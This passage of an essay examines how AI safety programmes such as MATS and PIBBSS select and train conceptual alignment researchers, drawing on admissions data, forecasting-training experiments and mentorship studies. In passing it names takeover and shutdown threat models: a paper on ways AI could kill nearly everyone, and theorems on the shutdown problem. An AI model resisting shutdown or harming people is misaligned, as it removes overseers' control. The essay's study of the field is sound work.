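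MATS uses similar terms to describe what its theory mentors want. One of them, Abram Demski, studies when people can justifiably trust an AI, and rates applicants for his projects by "philosophical skill times mathematical skill". He writes that someone with great mathematical depth and no philosophy might have trouble telling which assumptions and theorems are useful or interesting. Because he multiplies the two, an applicant with 5 out of 10 for each skill scores 25, higher than a mathematician with 10 for mathematics and 2 for philosophy, who scores 20. The formula is only a rule of thumb, and Demski says a lopsided applicant could still be an acceptable fit.

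Levine imagines an AI tool for proving inequalities that returns a correct, machine-checked proof of a weaker statement than the user intended, because its developers did not properly define what they wanted. A mathematician working on honesty or agency could make the same mistake by proving something true about a definition that leaves out what people were worried about, and nothing in the proof would reveal the omission.

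Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal in July 2026 for work that helped prove the André–Oort conjecture, is more optimistic. Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* quotes him as saying that nobody yet has the right ideas for a safe superintelligence, and that mathematicians are "extremely comfortable" in that position. He is right that they are used to working for years without an answer. But a mathematician can show with a proof that a problem is solved, which is often impossible in conceptual alignment research.

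When Tsimerman announced that he was joining OpenAI to work on safety, the machine learning professor Luca Ambrogioni compared it to "hiring Lionel Messi as project manager", according to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize*. The comparison is apt only if mathematics and AI safety need different abilities, which is the point in dispute.

A great mathematician might also not be interested. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) is a warning signed by 25 Fields medallists, but the misalignment in its title is between the aims of AI companies and those of mathematicians. Tsimerman had followed AI with growing concern for a decade, and in 2025 he co-wrote a paper on ways it could kill nearly everyone. He is the closest thing so far to a real test of the Tao question. He will be scientific director of the new Mathematical AI Safety Institute,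 which aims to quantify the risks of AI (Hemmadi, 2026). Its first full research semester begins in January 2027, so the test has hardly started, and it will show only what one unusually motivated mathematician can do.

### Recruiting while AI takes over proofs

Mathematicians have a new reason to consider changing fields, because AI can now solve major open problems in theirs. *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken* (2026), in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that leading mathematicians met at OpenAI's offices in August 2026 to discuss what would be left for them. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, by a working mathematician, describes colleagues who met warnings about AI with incredulous stares a year earlier and now ask what they should do. The writer had no good answer for them and saw a critical opportunity for someone.

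Several organisations were already trying to bring people with mathematical training into AI safety. The Fields Institute's Centre for Mathematical AI in Toronto advertised two-year postdocs in mathematics for AI safety, jointly with PIBBSS, which now calls itself Principles of Intelligence. These are the longest positions among the newcomer programs described here, so they are the most likely to help people whose ability develops slowly. Dovetail, a small research group, offered ten weeks of paid work on definitions and theorems to anyone from a keen undergraduate to a postdoc who wanted to move into AI safety. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub wrote to students at Oxford's Mathematical Institute about projects that use category theory and linear logic, and the Alignment Research Center looked for people with strong mathematics through MATS.

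Universities may make it easier for mathematicians to leave. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) gives the recommendations of thirty-two mathematicians from academia, government and industry who met at Harvard in October. They want lasting partnerships between the three sectors, with AI safety among the purposes, and flexible leave and joint appointments for people who move between them. They also suggest that departments could temporarily accept research statements with no plans for future research, which shows how uncertain mathematicians have become about what they will be working on.

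The same change makes one of these recruits' skills, proving theorems, less scarce. Levine reports that an automated pipeline can already write machine-checked proofs that particular pairs of programs will cooperate. Suppose AI assistance raises everyone's mathematical score in Demski's formula to at least 9. The person who scores 5 for philosophy then has a total of 45, while the mathematician who scores 2 still has 20. Programs that select mainly for the ability to prove things may therefore be selecting for the less important factor. The Harvard group wants departments to give more credit for new questions, conjectures and research directions, and mathematicians who are good at those are probably better candidates for conceptual alignment research than the fastest provers. They would still need enough mathematics to tell whether an AI's theorem means what they hoped.

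### Staying is not the same as being good

PIBBSS's organisers had worried that people from such varied fields would not commit to alignment. The first cohort did not confirm this worry, though they said it was too early to tell. They thought the 2022 fellowship had made a significant difference to 12 of the 20 fellows, some of whom changed careers or research direction. In 2023 they were pleasantly surprised by how many fellows remained committed. Alumni have published, taught university courses on AI safety, joined other training programs, and gone to work at organisations that include OpenAI and Anthropic. All of this increases the number of people in the field, but a person can do any of it without being a strong conceptual researcher.

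In 2023, one PIBBSS mentor thought a fellow had a 20% chance of clearly surpassing everyone else in alignment. If no one else in that cohort of 18 had any such chance, PIBBSS would need about five similar cohorts to expect one such researcher. Mentors may also overrate their own fellows, so the number of cohorts needed could be much higher.

Ability from other fields seems to have transferred best when someone in alignment had already posed the question. Thornley rebutted an argument that alignment theorists had been making for years, and researchers at MIRI had described the shutdown problem long before he proved theorems about it. Entrants in the ELK contest answered a question that Christiano and colleagues had explained in a long report. Weil chose his own question, but it was about law, in which he was already an expert. There is much less evidence that newcomers can find the important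 questions in alignment itself, and a seven-month fellowship is hardly long enough to show that they can.

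## How do mentorship programs select and shape conceptual and empirical researchers?

Refine's organiser decided against a second cohort partly because he thought MATS was already doing well at producing conceptual researchers. MATS is the best-documented mentorship program in AI safety. It began as a pilot in which five people spent about two months on research projects, and Evan Hubinger was its first mentor. By summer 2026, about 2,200 people were applying for roughly 120 places. Participants, called fellows, do research under an experienced mentor for ten to twelve weeks, and many stay on for several more months.

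MATS staff have interviewed employers about the researchers they need, surveyed alumni and published long retrospectives. This evidence makes it fairly clear how MATS chooses people, but much less clear how much the program improves them.

### Three kinds of researcher

In the winter and spring of 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others for MATS about the people AI safety needed. They sorted researchers into three types. Iterators, such as Ethan Perez, are strong experimenters who set up short feedback loops. Connectors, such as Paul Christiano and Hubinger, are strong conceptual thinkers who link theory to experiments and choose their work based on original ideas about the problem. Amplifiers know enough to do research but contribute more by managing and communicating.

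Most connectors can also design and run experiments, so they are not quite the same as conceptual alignment researchers. According to yams and colleagues, there were few jobs for theorists whose work has no link to current AI systems. Someone who works on agent foundations with pen and paper is at the edge of the connector category, and probably has a harder time finding a job than the interviews suggest.

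Iterators are easy to spot. If two postdocs have spent the same time in academia, the one who has written substantially more papers of the same quality is the better Iterator. If two people get the same score on a coding test, the faster one is the better Iterator. Iterators are also fairly easy to train. A program can soon turn a technically able person into a useful researcher by giving them a problem and a community to support them.

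No interviewee had a set method for finding Connectors. Other researchers often recognise Connectors only once they are contributing to the field, or at least talking regularly with people in it. A few interviewees thought an intelligence test or a coding test would identify them, but most trusted long conversations with several experts, usually over some weeks. One suggested that MATS interview every applicant who passes a first screen, and thought this would be cheaper and more accurate than testing.

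Connectors also develop slowly. The interviewees repeatedly said that study and experiments are not enough, and that Connectors refine their ideas by arguing regularly with people who know the field. Without this, they tend to become attached to their first ideas. The people best able to argue with them are short of time and often work in offices that outsiders can't enter. A learner may also have little to show for months of such conversation.

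The claim describes a slow process, a kind of apprenticeship with many experts instead of a single master. It also implies that the ability is hard to judge from an application form but easier to judge after several weeks. If three experts each needed five hours with a candidate, assessing all 2,200 applicants would take 33,000 hours, or more than 16 years of one person's full-time work, while assessing a shortlist of 100 would take 1,500 hours. A program therefore has time to give the reliable test only to applicants it has already shortlisted using an unreliable one.

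Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, told the podcast host Haimes that he once asked Buck Shlegeris, a Connector who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, how to make more people like him. Shlegeris said he would have them read textbooks on game theory and evolutionary biology, along with history and psychology. That approach sounds teachable, if slow, but Kidd added that Shlegeris's own group at MATS mostly trains Iterators.

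### Choosing people who are nearly there

It usually takes years to acquire the skills to contribute to AI safety, but the main phase of MATS lasted only ten weeks in 2024. The program therefore depends heavily on selection, according to yams and colleagues. They found it more reliable to choose applicants who are "90 percent of the way there" than to train even a very fast learner from scratch.

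In the interview with Haimes, Kidd said more bluntly that MATS picks the best people, not the people it could improve most, and that "selection is more impactful than training" when designing such a program. He had read a lot about how to build research taste without finding a solid way to teach it. He thinks people acquire it mainly by coming up with many hypotheses, testing them and working out what went wrong. Like Nanda's advice, this approach suits experimenters better than theorists.

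MATS chooses people this way because Kidd thinks the field's main bottleneck is mentorship, so he wants people who can soon lead research and mentor others. On a hypothetical scale of research ability, MATS would choose an applicant who would go from 85 to 95 during the program over one who would go from 40 to 70, because the first could be supervising other people within a year or two. Because MATS rejects people like the second applicant, its record can't show whether a good program could turn them into strong researchers.

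The interviews led MATS to give more weight to Iterators in admissions, since they are easier to identify, train and place in jobs. It also decided to avoid selecting against Amplifiers. For Connectors, it wanted to serve "less as a bootcamp and more as a residency program", giving them regular contact with good researchers and letting them direct their own development, without putting much weight on their short-term output.

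One justification for favouring Iterators was that, with enough experience, they often fit well in Connector roles. If so, people can learn at least some conceptual skill by doing experiments for years. This is hard to reconcile with the interviewees' claim that experience alone is not enough, unless the Iterators who move into those roles are the ones who also spend years arguing about the big questions.

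At least one MATS mentor has tried something like a residency. The mentor had spent a three-month internship in 2017 mostly sitting and thinking about AI safety, produced only some blog posts, and credited the internship with encouraging deeper thinking later. For a recent cohort, the mentor chose people who seemed happy to do the same without feeling pressure to produce anything. But even when mentors want fellows to think, a visible project does more for fellows' careers, which is the same pressure that keeps Wentworth's Bob on easy problems. An applicant with no doctorate or coding skills said it had been incredibly hard to find a mentor who would make room for just thinking.

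### Who would hire a Connector?

In 2024 most organisations wanted Iterators, and few wanted Connectors without experience and a record of important ideas. One interviewee, asked whether their organisation could use another "big ideas" person, said the ideas would have to be really good because there were already plenty of people with bad ones. Funders of independent researchers also preferred proposals within a few established directions. Yet many aspiring Connectors were applying to MATS, and yams and colleagues suspected that the field was attracting too many inexperienced ones.

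A commenter on their report objected to relying on existing organisations' answers, comparing it to asking companies how many chief executives they want. Each company wants one and already has one, but the economy may still lack people who could start companies. A co-author replied that they had deliberately said little about founding new organisations. This is a serious gap, because most small safety organisations form around one Connector's idea and then hire people to carry it out. Existing organisations have no vacancy for a person who would think of an important idea the field is missing.

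Haimes put a similar worry to Kidd, comparing Iterators to paralegals in a profession that is short of lawyers. Kidd thought this undersold Iterators, who need good taste within an established approach. He also said that leading Connectors had told him they had more ideas than people to work on them. He asks those who think all the current ideas are hopeless how they would recognise a good one. The question is fair, but it is also a problem for Kidd, because if nobody can recognise a good new idea, the leading Connectors may be wrong that they have enough.

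MATS repeated the exercise in late 2025, when John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. MATS reported that many technical organisations could not grow because they had too few senior people to supervise new hires. They therefore hired only people who needed very little supervision, and relied heavily on recommendations from researchers they knew. If people learn conceptual skill through close contact with experienced researchers, this shortage tends to continue, because organisations that can't spare time to supervise juniors will later have fewer seniors.

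Employers also said that three months is often too short to distinguish people who can do research independently from people who do well only under close supervision. Some wanted programs to observe candidates for longer. Others wanted trials of only four weeks, to see four or five times as many people, though this would mean giving up the research those people would otherwise have done. Such a trial would select for talent but provide hardly any training. It might suit Iterators, whom employers can judge by watching them work. Employers would learn less about Connectors, unless the candidates spent the four weeks in the sort of conversations that interviewees trusted in 2024.

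The biggest change was in what employers expected. They still preferred Iterators, but most of the technical organisations thought Connectors would become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the day-to-day work of running experiments. This is only a forecast, and Teichman told a reader that MATS had not formally checked how well the 2024 report had held up. But if the forecast is right and Connectors take years to develop, the people employers will want at the end of 2027 would need to have been training for some time already, and a program that waits for the job advertisements will start too late.

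### How much of MATS is theory

MATS originally stood for "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars" and now stands for "Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security". The loss of "Theory" reflects fairly well how the program has changed.

In summer 2023, 60 people worked with 15 mentors at MATS, including John Wentworth. Even then, about a third of the final projects evaluated models or demonstrated dangerous behaviour, and a fifth were about the inner workings of neural networks (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023). Mentors for the next cohort, in winter 2023–24, included the theorists Vanessa Kosoy and Caspar Oesterheld, but MATS described that cohort as the most dominated by empirical research up to that point. By winter 2024–25, MATS had sorted its mentors into five tracks, and the one closest to theory was called "agency". At the closing symposium for the early 2026 cohort, which had at least 87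 people, MATS counted six posters on agency.

In reply to critics in 2025, MATS's leadership accepted that the proportion of fellows with a strong Connector disposition had probably fallen, but thought their number had generally risen because the program had grown. Nobody has published a count, and MATS says that Connectors are extremely hard to identify in advance, so its impression of how many it admits is less reliable than its count of people who can code.

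MATS now has a separate theory track, whose autumn 2026 run ended on 4 December. MATS describes the track as a bet that experiments on today's models won't settle some of the hardest alignment questions. The mentors included Demski and researchers from the Alignment Research Center, and another group worked on singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that its proponents use to study how networks learn. Other projects were further from conceptual alignment research, including the security of AI agents and tools to help groups of people reason.

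For this track, MATS wanted applicants who could direct their own work and had already done hard formal work, ideally with writing that mentors could read. Their academic background mattered less. As in its other selection, MATS was choosing people who were nearly ready, in this case theorists. It expected fellows to produce something concrete by the end, such as a paper or a formal result, though it recognised that theory takes longer and expected many of them to keep improving their work afterwards. The ten-week deadline is more like the bootcamp than the residency that MATS had proposed for Connectors in 2024.

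### Ratings and careers

In summer 2023, MATS mentors rated their fellows' technical skill at 7.0 out of 10 on average, where 5 meant average for a researcher in that area. They rated research taste at 7.1, where 7 meant that the fellow could usually find and pursue good directions independently. These ratings are high for people who were mostly at an early stage, but MATS collected them only once, so they don't show whether anyone improved. Mentors also have different standards, and they have some reason to think well of people they chose.

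The winter 2023–24 cohort is more informative because MATS asked its 63 fellows to rate themselves at the start and end of the program. On average, their ratings rose by 1.35 points out of 10 for research taste and about 1.5 for technical skill. These gains may be real, but they are self-reported, and there was no comparison group. Some fellows' ratings fell, perhaps because they had learned how much they didn't know.

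In an unsigned analysis of its application records, MATS (2026) found that mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 over four cohorts. Over roughly the same period, the program's acceptance rate fell from about 15% in the winter of 2023–24 to 7% or less in summer 2025. Mentors may judge fellows against what they have come to expect from MATS, or the extra selection may not have found better people. The analysis also found that mentors' scores for four different qualities, including research execution and commitment to the mission, mostly rose and fell together. Mentors probably form a general impression of a person and base every score on it, which makes the ratings a poor guide to who is a strong conceptual thinker and who is just good to work with.

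MATS says that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security and about 10% have co-founded organisations. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports that 57 of the 75 people whose last involvement was with the sixth cohort or its extension had published since. From the ninth cohort, 12 of 87 had published, but they had had only a few months to do so.

When MATS asked alumni in 2024 how the program had affected their publications, 10% said they had published more than six months sooner, and 14% said one to six months sooner. Only 8% thought it had made their work much better. MATS later asked alumni how the program had helped them, and 123 chose to answer. The most common answer was better research or technical skill, which 32 people mentioned, but 30 mentioned a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. These last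 three can get someone a job without improving their research, although connections may improve it later. Alumni with good news also tend to answer such surveys more often.

None of these figures separate theory fellows from experimenters, so the evidence about theorists consists of individual cases. Kosoy said that one cohort had brought her a researcher for her own line of work and several valuable posts on the Alignment Forum. Alumni also co-founded Timaeus and Simplex, two organisations that use ideas from mathematics and physics to understand neural networks. Timaeus works on singular learning theory, which is now part of the theory track. It is unclear whether these founders learned to do theoretical work at MATS, since people who start mathematical research organisations probably arrived with a good deal of mathematics.

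In summer 2023, 61% of fellows said that at least half of the program's value came from their mentor. One put the share above 90% because the mentor kept noticing slight misconceptions in the fellow's research. Another valued how fellows spent all day telling each other which approaches would fail, and guessed that this made improving a research idea about three times faster. Conceptual researchers usually lack such quick feedback, but Rocket and colleagues did not say which of these fellows were theorists.

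### What an admission score can find

The size of a program's selection effect depends on how closely its admission score tracks the ability it is looking for.

Suppose that 10,000 people apply to a program, 100 of them (1%) are strong, and the program admits the 1,000 with the highest scores. Assume that ability and scores both follow a bell curve, each measured in standard deviations above the average applicant. Strong applicants then have an ability of at least 2.33, with an average of 2.67. To get in, an applicant needs a score of at least 1.28.

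If the correlation between score and ability is 0.4, a typical strong applicant can expect a score of

0.4 × 2.67 = 1.07

which is below the line. Scores vary around this figure, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.4²), or about 0.92, so some strong applicants get in anyway. About 41 of the 100 do, and the program rejects the other 59. The admitted group is about 4% strong, four times the share among applicants, but 96% of the people in it are not strong.

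With a correlation of 0.6, the typical strong applicant's expected score rises to 1.60, which is above the cutoff. About 65 of the 100 strong applicants get in, and they make up 6.5% of those admitted.

MATS admits a smaller share of its applicants than this. If 1% of its 2,200 applicants were strong, it would have 22 strong applicants for 120 places. The table gives the results for both programs.

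| Places | Correlation between score and ability | Strong applicants admitted | Strong applicants rejected | Share of admitted group who are strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 for 10,000 applicants | 0.4 | 41 | 59 | 4% |
| 1,000 for 10,000 applicants | 0.6 | 65 | 35 | 6.5% |
| 120 for 2,200 applicants | 0.4 | 6 | 16 | 5% |
| 120 for 2,200 applicants | 0.6 | 11 | 11 | 9% |

Correlations in this range are realistic. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* used people's applications to predict how mentors later rated them. In three cohorts, the applications accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings, which corresponds to correlations of about 0.28, 0.58 and 0.51. In MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, four reviewer scores for qualities such as independence and publication record accounted for 16% and 18% of the variation,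 which corresponds to correlations of about 0.40 and 0.42.

The true figure could be higher, because MATS has ratings only for people it admitted. They all had strong applications, so the data lack the differences that would matter most across the whole pool. The figure could also be lower, because MATS derived each formula from fewer than 100 people and tested it on the same people, which makes the formula look better than it is. The ratings are also an imperfect measure of ability.

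Looking only at people who were admitted can make a selection test seem less useful than it is. Applicants who did well on a coding test were considerably more likely to be admitted, but among those admitted, test results had almost no relation to mentors' ratings. The test may be useless, or applicants with poor results may have been admitted only when they had other strengths that made up for their weaker coding.

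For Connectors, the correlation is probably at the lower end. Most of the fellows in these data were experimenters, and mathematics made up only 7% of the score for MATS's 2026 empirical track. The people interviewed in 2024 thought Connectors were much harder to identify from an application than Iterators. That difficulty is a better reason for MATS to favour Iterators than any shortage of good Connectors among its applicants. Even if good Connectors and good Iterators were equally common, an admissions process would find more Iterators because they are easier to identify.

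Kidd believes that MATS rarely rejects people who are really good. On the assumptions above, rejecting only one in ten of the 22 strong applicants would require a very accurate score, with a correlation of nearly 0.9. He may have a less demanding standard in mind, and applicants who are obviously good in several ways are easier to spot. But MATS has said, when explaining its admissions in 2023, that it would "rather risk rejecting a strong participant than admitting a weak" one. With only 120 places and a moderately accurate score, it probably rejects many strong applicants regardless of that preference.

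### Comparing people on either side of the line

In the example with a correlation of 0.4, the 9,000 rejected applicants include 59 strong ones, or about 0.7%. Alumni are six times as likely to be strong as rejected applicants, even though the program has taught them nothing. With a correlation of 0.6, they are about 17 times as likely. We would expect excellent alumni, happy mentors and a long list of new organisations from selection alone, so we can't use them to estimate the size of the training effect.

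Kidd acknowledges that the counterfactuals are hard to see, although mentors at MATS choose people in different ways, which allows some comparisons. Asking fellows what they would have done otherwise doesn't help much. In summer 2023, half of them said they might have done independent research, and nearly half said they might have studied on their own. All 17 who answered an optional question thought they would have spent the time less usefully, but they had just finished the program and hadn't experienced the alternative.

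A better method would be to compare the last people admitted with the first people turned away. In summer 2026, each group of mentors ranked its applicants, and MATS made about 120 offers and put about 63 people on a waiting list. Suppose a group had six places. Its sixth and seventh applicants were probably about equally good, because nobody can rank applicants that precisely, but only the sixth got in.

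MATS could follow applicants ranked near its admission cutoff for several years and ask experienced researchers to rate their work without knowing who had attended. If the program only selects good researchers, ratings should fall gradually down the ranking, but if it also trains them, there should be an extra drop at the cutoff. For example, if the average rating fell by 0.1 with each place but by 0.6 between the last person admitted and the first rejected, the program's estimated effect would be 0.5. MATS would need to pool many rankings, since any two people could differ by that much through luck.

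The comparison could go wrong in several ways. Some people on the waiting list get in when others decline, so MATS would have to leave them out or adjust for them. Those who never get in often join another program, and the comparison then measures MATS against that program rather than against no program. The result would also apply only to people near the admission cutoff. Strong Connectors whom the score missed may be far below the cutoff, and might have gained more or less from MATS than those who nearly got in.

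In 2026, most MATS applicants needed a high enough score to reach the final stage, but MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* describes three other routes for people with lower scores. Comparing those who became fellows with rejected applicants who had the same scores would be a first step toward estimating the program's effect. This comparison would be weaker than one between applicants ranked next to each other, because someone presumably had a reason to advance the lower scorers.

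The largest difficulty for theorists is sample size. Detecting a difference between a 30% and a 40% success rate takes about 350 people in each group. With 63 people on each waiting list, MATS could reach that after six cohorts, or about two years at its 2026 rate of three cohorts a year. If only six people on each list were theorists, it would take 58 cohorts, or nearly 20 years. Rating the quality of people's work on a scale would require fewer people than counting successes, and MATS could combine its lists with those of PIBBSS and Iliad, which recruit more theorists. All three would have to start tracking the people they reject, and wait long enough for slow developers to show their ability.

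## What does research on other intellectual skills show about training and selection?

Researchers who study the forecasting of world events have made two comparisons that AI safety programs lack. One compares people who won and lost a lottery for places on a course, and the other compares people who just made an admission cutoff with people who just missed it. Forecasting, like conceptual research, depends on judgment about things nobody can check yet.

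### A short course in forecasting

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, began a tournament in which five university-based groups competed to predict world events. One group, the Good Judgment Project, used its entry to run experiments. Its volunteers, all with at least a bachelor's degree, gave probabilities for events such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office before 1 January 2012, and could revise them until each question closed.

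Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) describe the tournament's first two years in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*. They randomly assigned people to either no training or an interactive module lasting about 45 minutes. The module taught people to ask how often similar events had happened before, to average several estimates, and to watch for habits such as overconfidence. They also randomly assigned people to work alone or in a team whose members shared information and criticised one another's reasoning on a website. In the first year, 1,593 people took part in these experiments, in nine groups of about 177.

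The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened for each possible outcome. Lower scores are better. Someone who calls an event 90% likely scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 if it happens, and (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% to yes-or-no questions scores 0.5.

After the first year, the project took the best 2% of its forecasters, 60 people, called them superforecasters and put them in five teams of twelve. The table shows average scores in the second year for questions that stayed open at least a month, grouped by when people made their forecasts.

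| Second-year group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In a team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In a team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle weeks, training lowered the error of people working alone from 0.39 to 0.36, or about 8%. Working in a team without training lowered it by 18%, and combining the two lowered it by 28%. The gain from training alone was small, but the training took only 45 minutes and the benefit lasted through a forecasting season of eight to ten months. The project repeated the experiment for four years, and each year trained people working alone did 6% to 12% better than untrained people working alone.

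The main weakness of the experiment is that people chose which questions to answer and when. Forecasting gets easier as the deadline approaches, so someone who waits can look more skilled than they are. Mellers and colleagues found that training still helped after they allowed for when people made their first forecast and how often they updated it. But a 2025 reanalysis of the same two years used a different statistical model to estimate people's underlying ability. Once it allowed for such factors, the effects of training and teamwork shrank or disappeared, and in some cases reversed.

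Part of this disagreement is about what counts as skill. If training leads people to update their forecasts more often, an analysis that holds updating constant will remove some of the training's benefit. An intelligence agency that just wants accurate forecasts needn't care how the training works, but it matters to someone who wants to know whether people became better judges.

In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) tried to work out what the training had changed, by dividing forecasters' errors into three parts. Suppose people are estimating the chance that two tosses of a fair coin will both come up heads, which is 25%. Someone who thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 36%, which is bias. Someone who learns the result of the first toss will say 50% or 0%, and these answers vary because they contain information. Someone who hears the result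 of an unrelated toss and mistakes it for one of the two will also say 50% or 0%, but this variation is noise.

One study looked at forecasts made 30 days before the outcome was known. A short training course made people who worked alone about 10% more accurate, almost entirely by reducing noise. The estimated information in their forecasts was 0.34 with or without training, on a scale where 1 means perfect knowledge. Among trained people, those in teams had more information than those working alone (0.45 against 0.31). So the course helped people use what they knew more consistently, but it didn't help them know or notice more. If conceptual research is similar, a short course in finding flaws might make learners' objections more reliable without giving them better ideas.

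### Finding the best forecasters

In the middle weeks of the second year, the superforecasters' error was 0.19, about half the 0.39 of untrained people working alone. Trained people in ordinary teams had an error of 0.28, so training and ordinary teams can account for 0.11 of the 0.20 gap. The other 0.09 came from choosing the best people and putting them together.

The forecasters ranked highest in the first year did not fall back towards the average in the second, as they would have if the ranking had been mostly luck. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) describes a growing body of research in which forecasting skill looks like a stable trait. In the paper's own data, from two seasons of a tournament, intelligence measured before anyone made a forecast consistently predicted accuracy. Cognitive ability also mattered in the Good Judgment Project, but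 ability, training and frequent updating together explained only 10% to 20% of the differences in accuracy. Experience alone did not make returning forecasters significantly more accurate than newcomers.

But unlike the others, the superforecasters had been given excellent teammates and a flattering title. They also worked much harder, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams.

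Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick*, separated the effect of being placed on a top team from the effect of selecting good forecasters by comparing people just above and just below the cutoff for those teams. MATS could make the same comparison with its waiting lists. In the first year, the two groups were almost equally accurate. In the second year, those just above the cutoff were more accurate by 0.265 standard deviations (standard error 0.035), a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers counted everyone invited, whether or not they accepted, so greater motivation among those who accepted could not inflate the result. For comparison, the 45-minute training improved the scores of people working alone by about 0.15 on a similar scale that year.

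The superforecasters therefore owed part of their advantage to what happened after the project selected them. The jump probably overstates the effect of elite teammates alone, because some people just below the cutoff went back to working alone without training, whereas everyone who joined a top team got both training and teammates. The estimate also applies only to people who were already near the top 2%, and the effect might be quite different for average forecasters. Mellers and her co-authors called superforecasters "partly discovered and partly created" in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*.

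### Studying philosophy

A philosophy degree lasts much longer than 45 minutes and consists largely of making and criticising arguments. Philosophers do better than other people on tests of reasoning, but philosophy also attracts students who were already good at reasoning. In *Does Studying Philosophy Make People Better Thinkers?*, Michael Prinzing and Michael Vazquez reviewed the research and found no evidence that studying philosophy caused the difference.

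Prinzing and Vazquez (2025), in *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers*, compared students' results on the SAT, which Americans take before university, with their later results on the GRE and LSAT, the admission tests for graduate schools and law schools. Future philosophy majors started out with stronger verbal skills and were more curious and open-minded. In *Studying Philosophy Makes People Better Thinkers*, published in Daily Nous, they explain that after adjusting for SAT scores, they still found philosophy majors significantly ahead on the verbal part of the GRE and on the LSAT. There was no significant difference on the quantitative part of the GRE, but philosophy majors also scored higher on a measure of intellectual habits.

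The absence of a quantitative advantage is a point in favour of training. If philosophy majors were simply cleverer in ways the SAT had missed, we might expect them to be better at mathematics too. But philosophy attracts people with verbal strengths in particular, and the SAT measures those imperfectly. Suppose that future philosophy majors begin half a standard deviation ahead in verbal reasoning, and that 80% of the variation in SAT scores reflects real differences in that skill, while the rest is chance. Comparing students with equal SAT scores then removes only 80% of the head start:

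remaining head start = 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.1 standard deviations

Philosophy majors would score 0.1 standard deviations higher on the LSAT than other students with the same SAT scores, even if their courses had taught them nothing about reasoning. A larger gap would be evidence that the courses taught reasoning. Students also choose whether to take the LSAT, and philosophy majors who want to be lawyers may differ from other aspiring lawyers.

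It is also unclear how well these tests measure research ability. Each question has a right answer that a good student can find in minutes. A high score probably reflects skill at following and criticising arguments, which Thornley already had when he criticised the coherence theorems, but it is weaker evidence that a person will think of a new argument.

### Students of excellent mentors

Philosophy students learn mostly in classes, but many people in alignment think people learn conceptual skill by working closely with someone who has it. *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) compared scientists mentored by prizewinners with matched scientists who had other mentors. The prizewinners' protégés were two to four times as likely to win prizes, enter the US National Academy of Sciences or become stars in their fields.

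However, excellent mentors can choose excellent students. Matching controls only for differences in the records, and a mentor who has talked with a student for an hour knows things the records don't contain. Prizes and academy memberships also depend on reputation and nominations, and a prizewinning mentor is well placed to help with both. The fourfold difference is too large to dismiss, but we don't know how much of it comes from learning.

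Ma and colleagues also found that protégés did best when they worked on original topics rather than their mentors' and wrote no more than a small fraction of their papers with the mentor. This fits Benson-Tilsen's advice to students not to copy a mentor's view of the problem. But we would also see this pattern if the ablest students were simply the most likely to work independently.

When people meet a mentor may matter too. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) followed 18,856 biomedical researchers who had trained as both graduate students and postdocs, and found that their postdoctoral mentors mattered more to their success than their graduate mentors did. This could mean that people learn most from a mentor once they already know a good deal. But the postdoctoral mentors were probably also better at selecting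 people, because they could read an applicant's thesis, while graduate supervisors had to go mainly by grades.

These studies lack a case in which something other than a student's ability determined who got a good mentor. Fabian Waldinger found one in Nazi Germany. *A lesson from history* (Times Higher Education, 2010) reports that the government dismissed about 18% of the country's mathematics professors between 1933 and 1934, including some of the most eminent. Some departments lost famous mathematicians and others did not, for reasons unrelated to the ability of their doctoral students.

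In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) used the dismissals to estimate how the quality of a department's professors affects their students' careers. A one-standard-deviation increase in faculty quality raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points, of becoming a full professor by 10 points, and of ever being cited by 16 points. The dismissals did the most harm to students whose supervisors had been highly cited.

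This is the best evidence that close contact with excellent researchers makes people better at research, because the mentors' choice of students can hardly explain the result. Its main weakness is that the dismissals did more than lower the quality of the teaching. Some students lost their supervisor partway through a thesis, and so lost the person who would have recommended them for jobs. This must have caused some of the damage to their careers, and it would have hurt students of the best-connected professors most. The objection applies less to the effect on publishing the dissertation than to the effect on becoming a professor, though a supervisor can help with publication too.

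A follow-up study, *Peer Effects in Science*, used the same dismissals to study scientists who were already professors. Their productivity did not depend on the quality of their own department, but it depended strongly on the quality of their co-authors. Good colleagues in the same department therefore seem to matter mainly for people who don't yet have a professional network elsewhere, which includes most newcomers to conceptual alignment research.

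Waldinger measured the effect of good mentors on mathematics doctoral students, whom universities had already selected. The effect was large, and it came from years of contact. This doesn't show that people can learn research only by apprenticeship, since students in the weaker departments also had supervisors, and some of those students presumably did well.

### Differences that last

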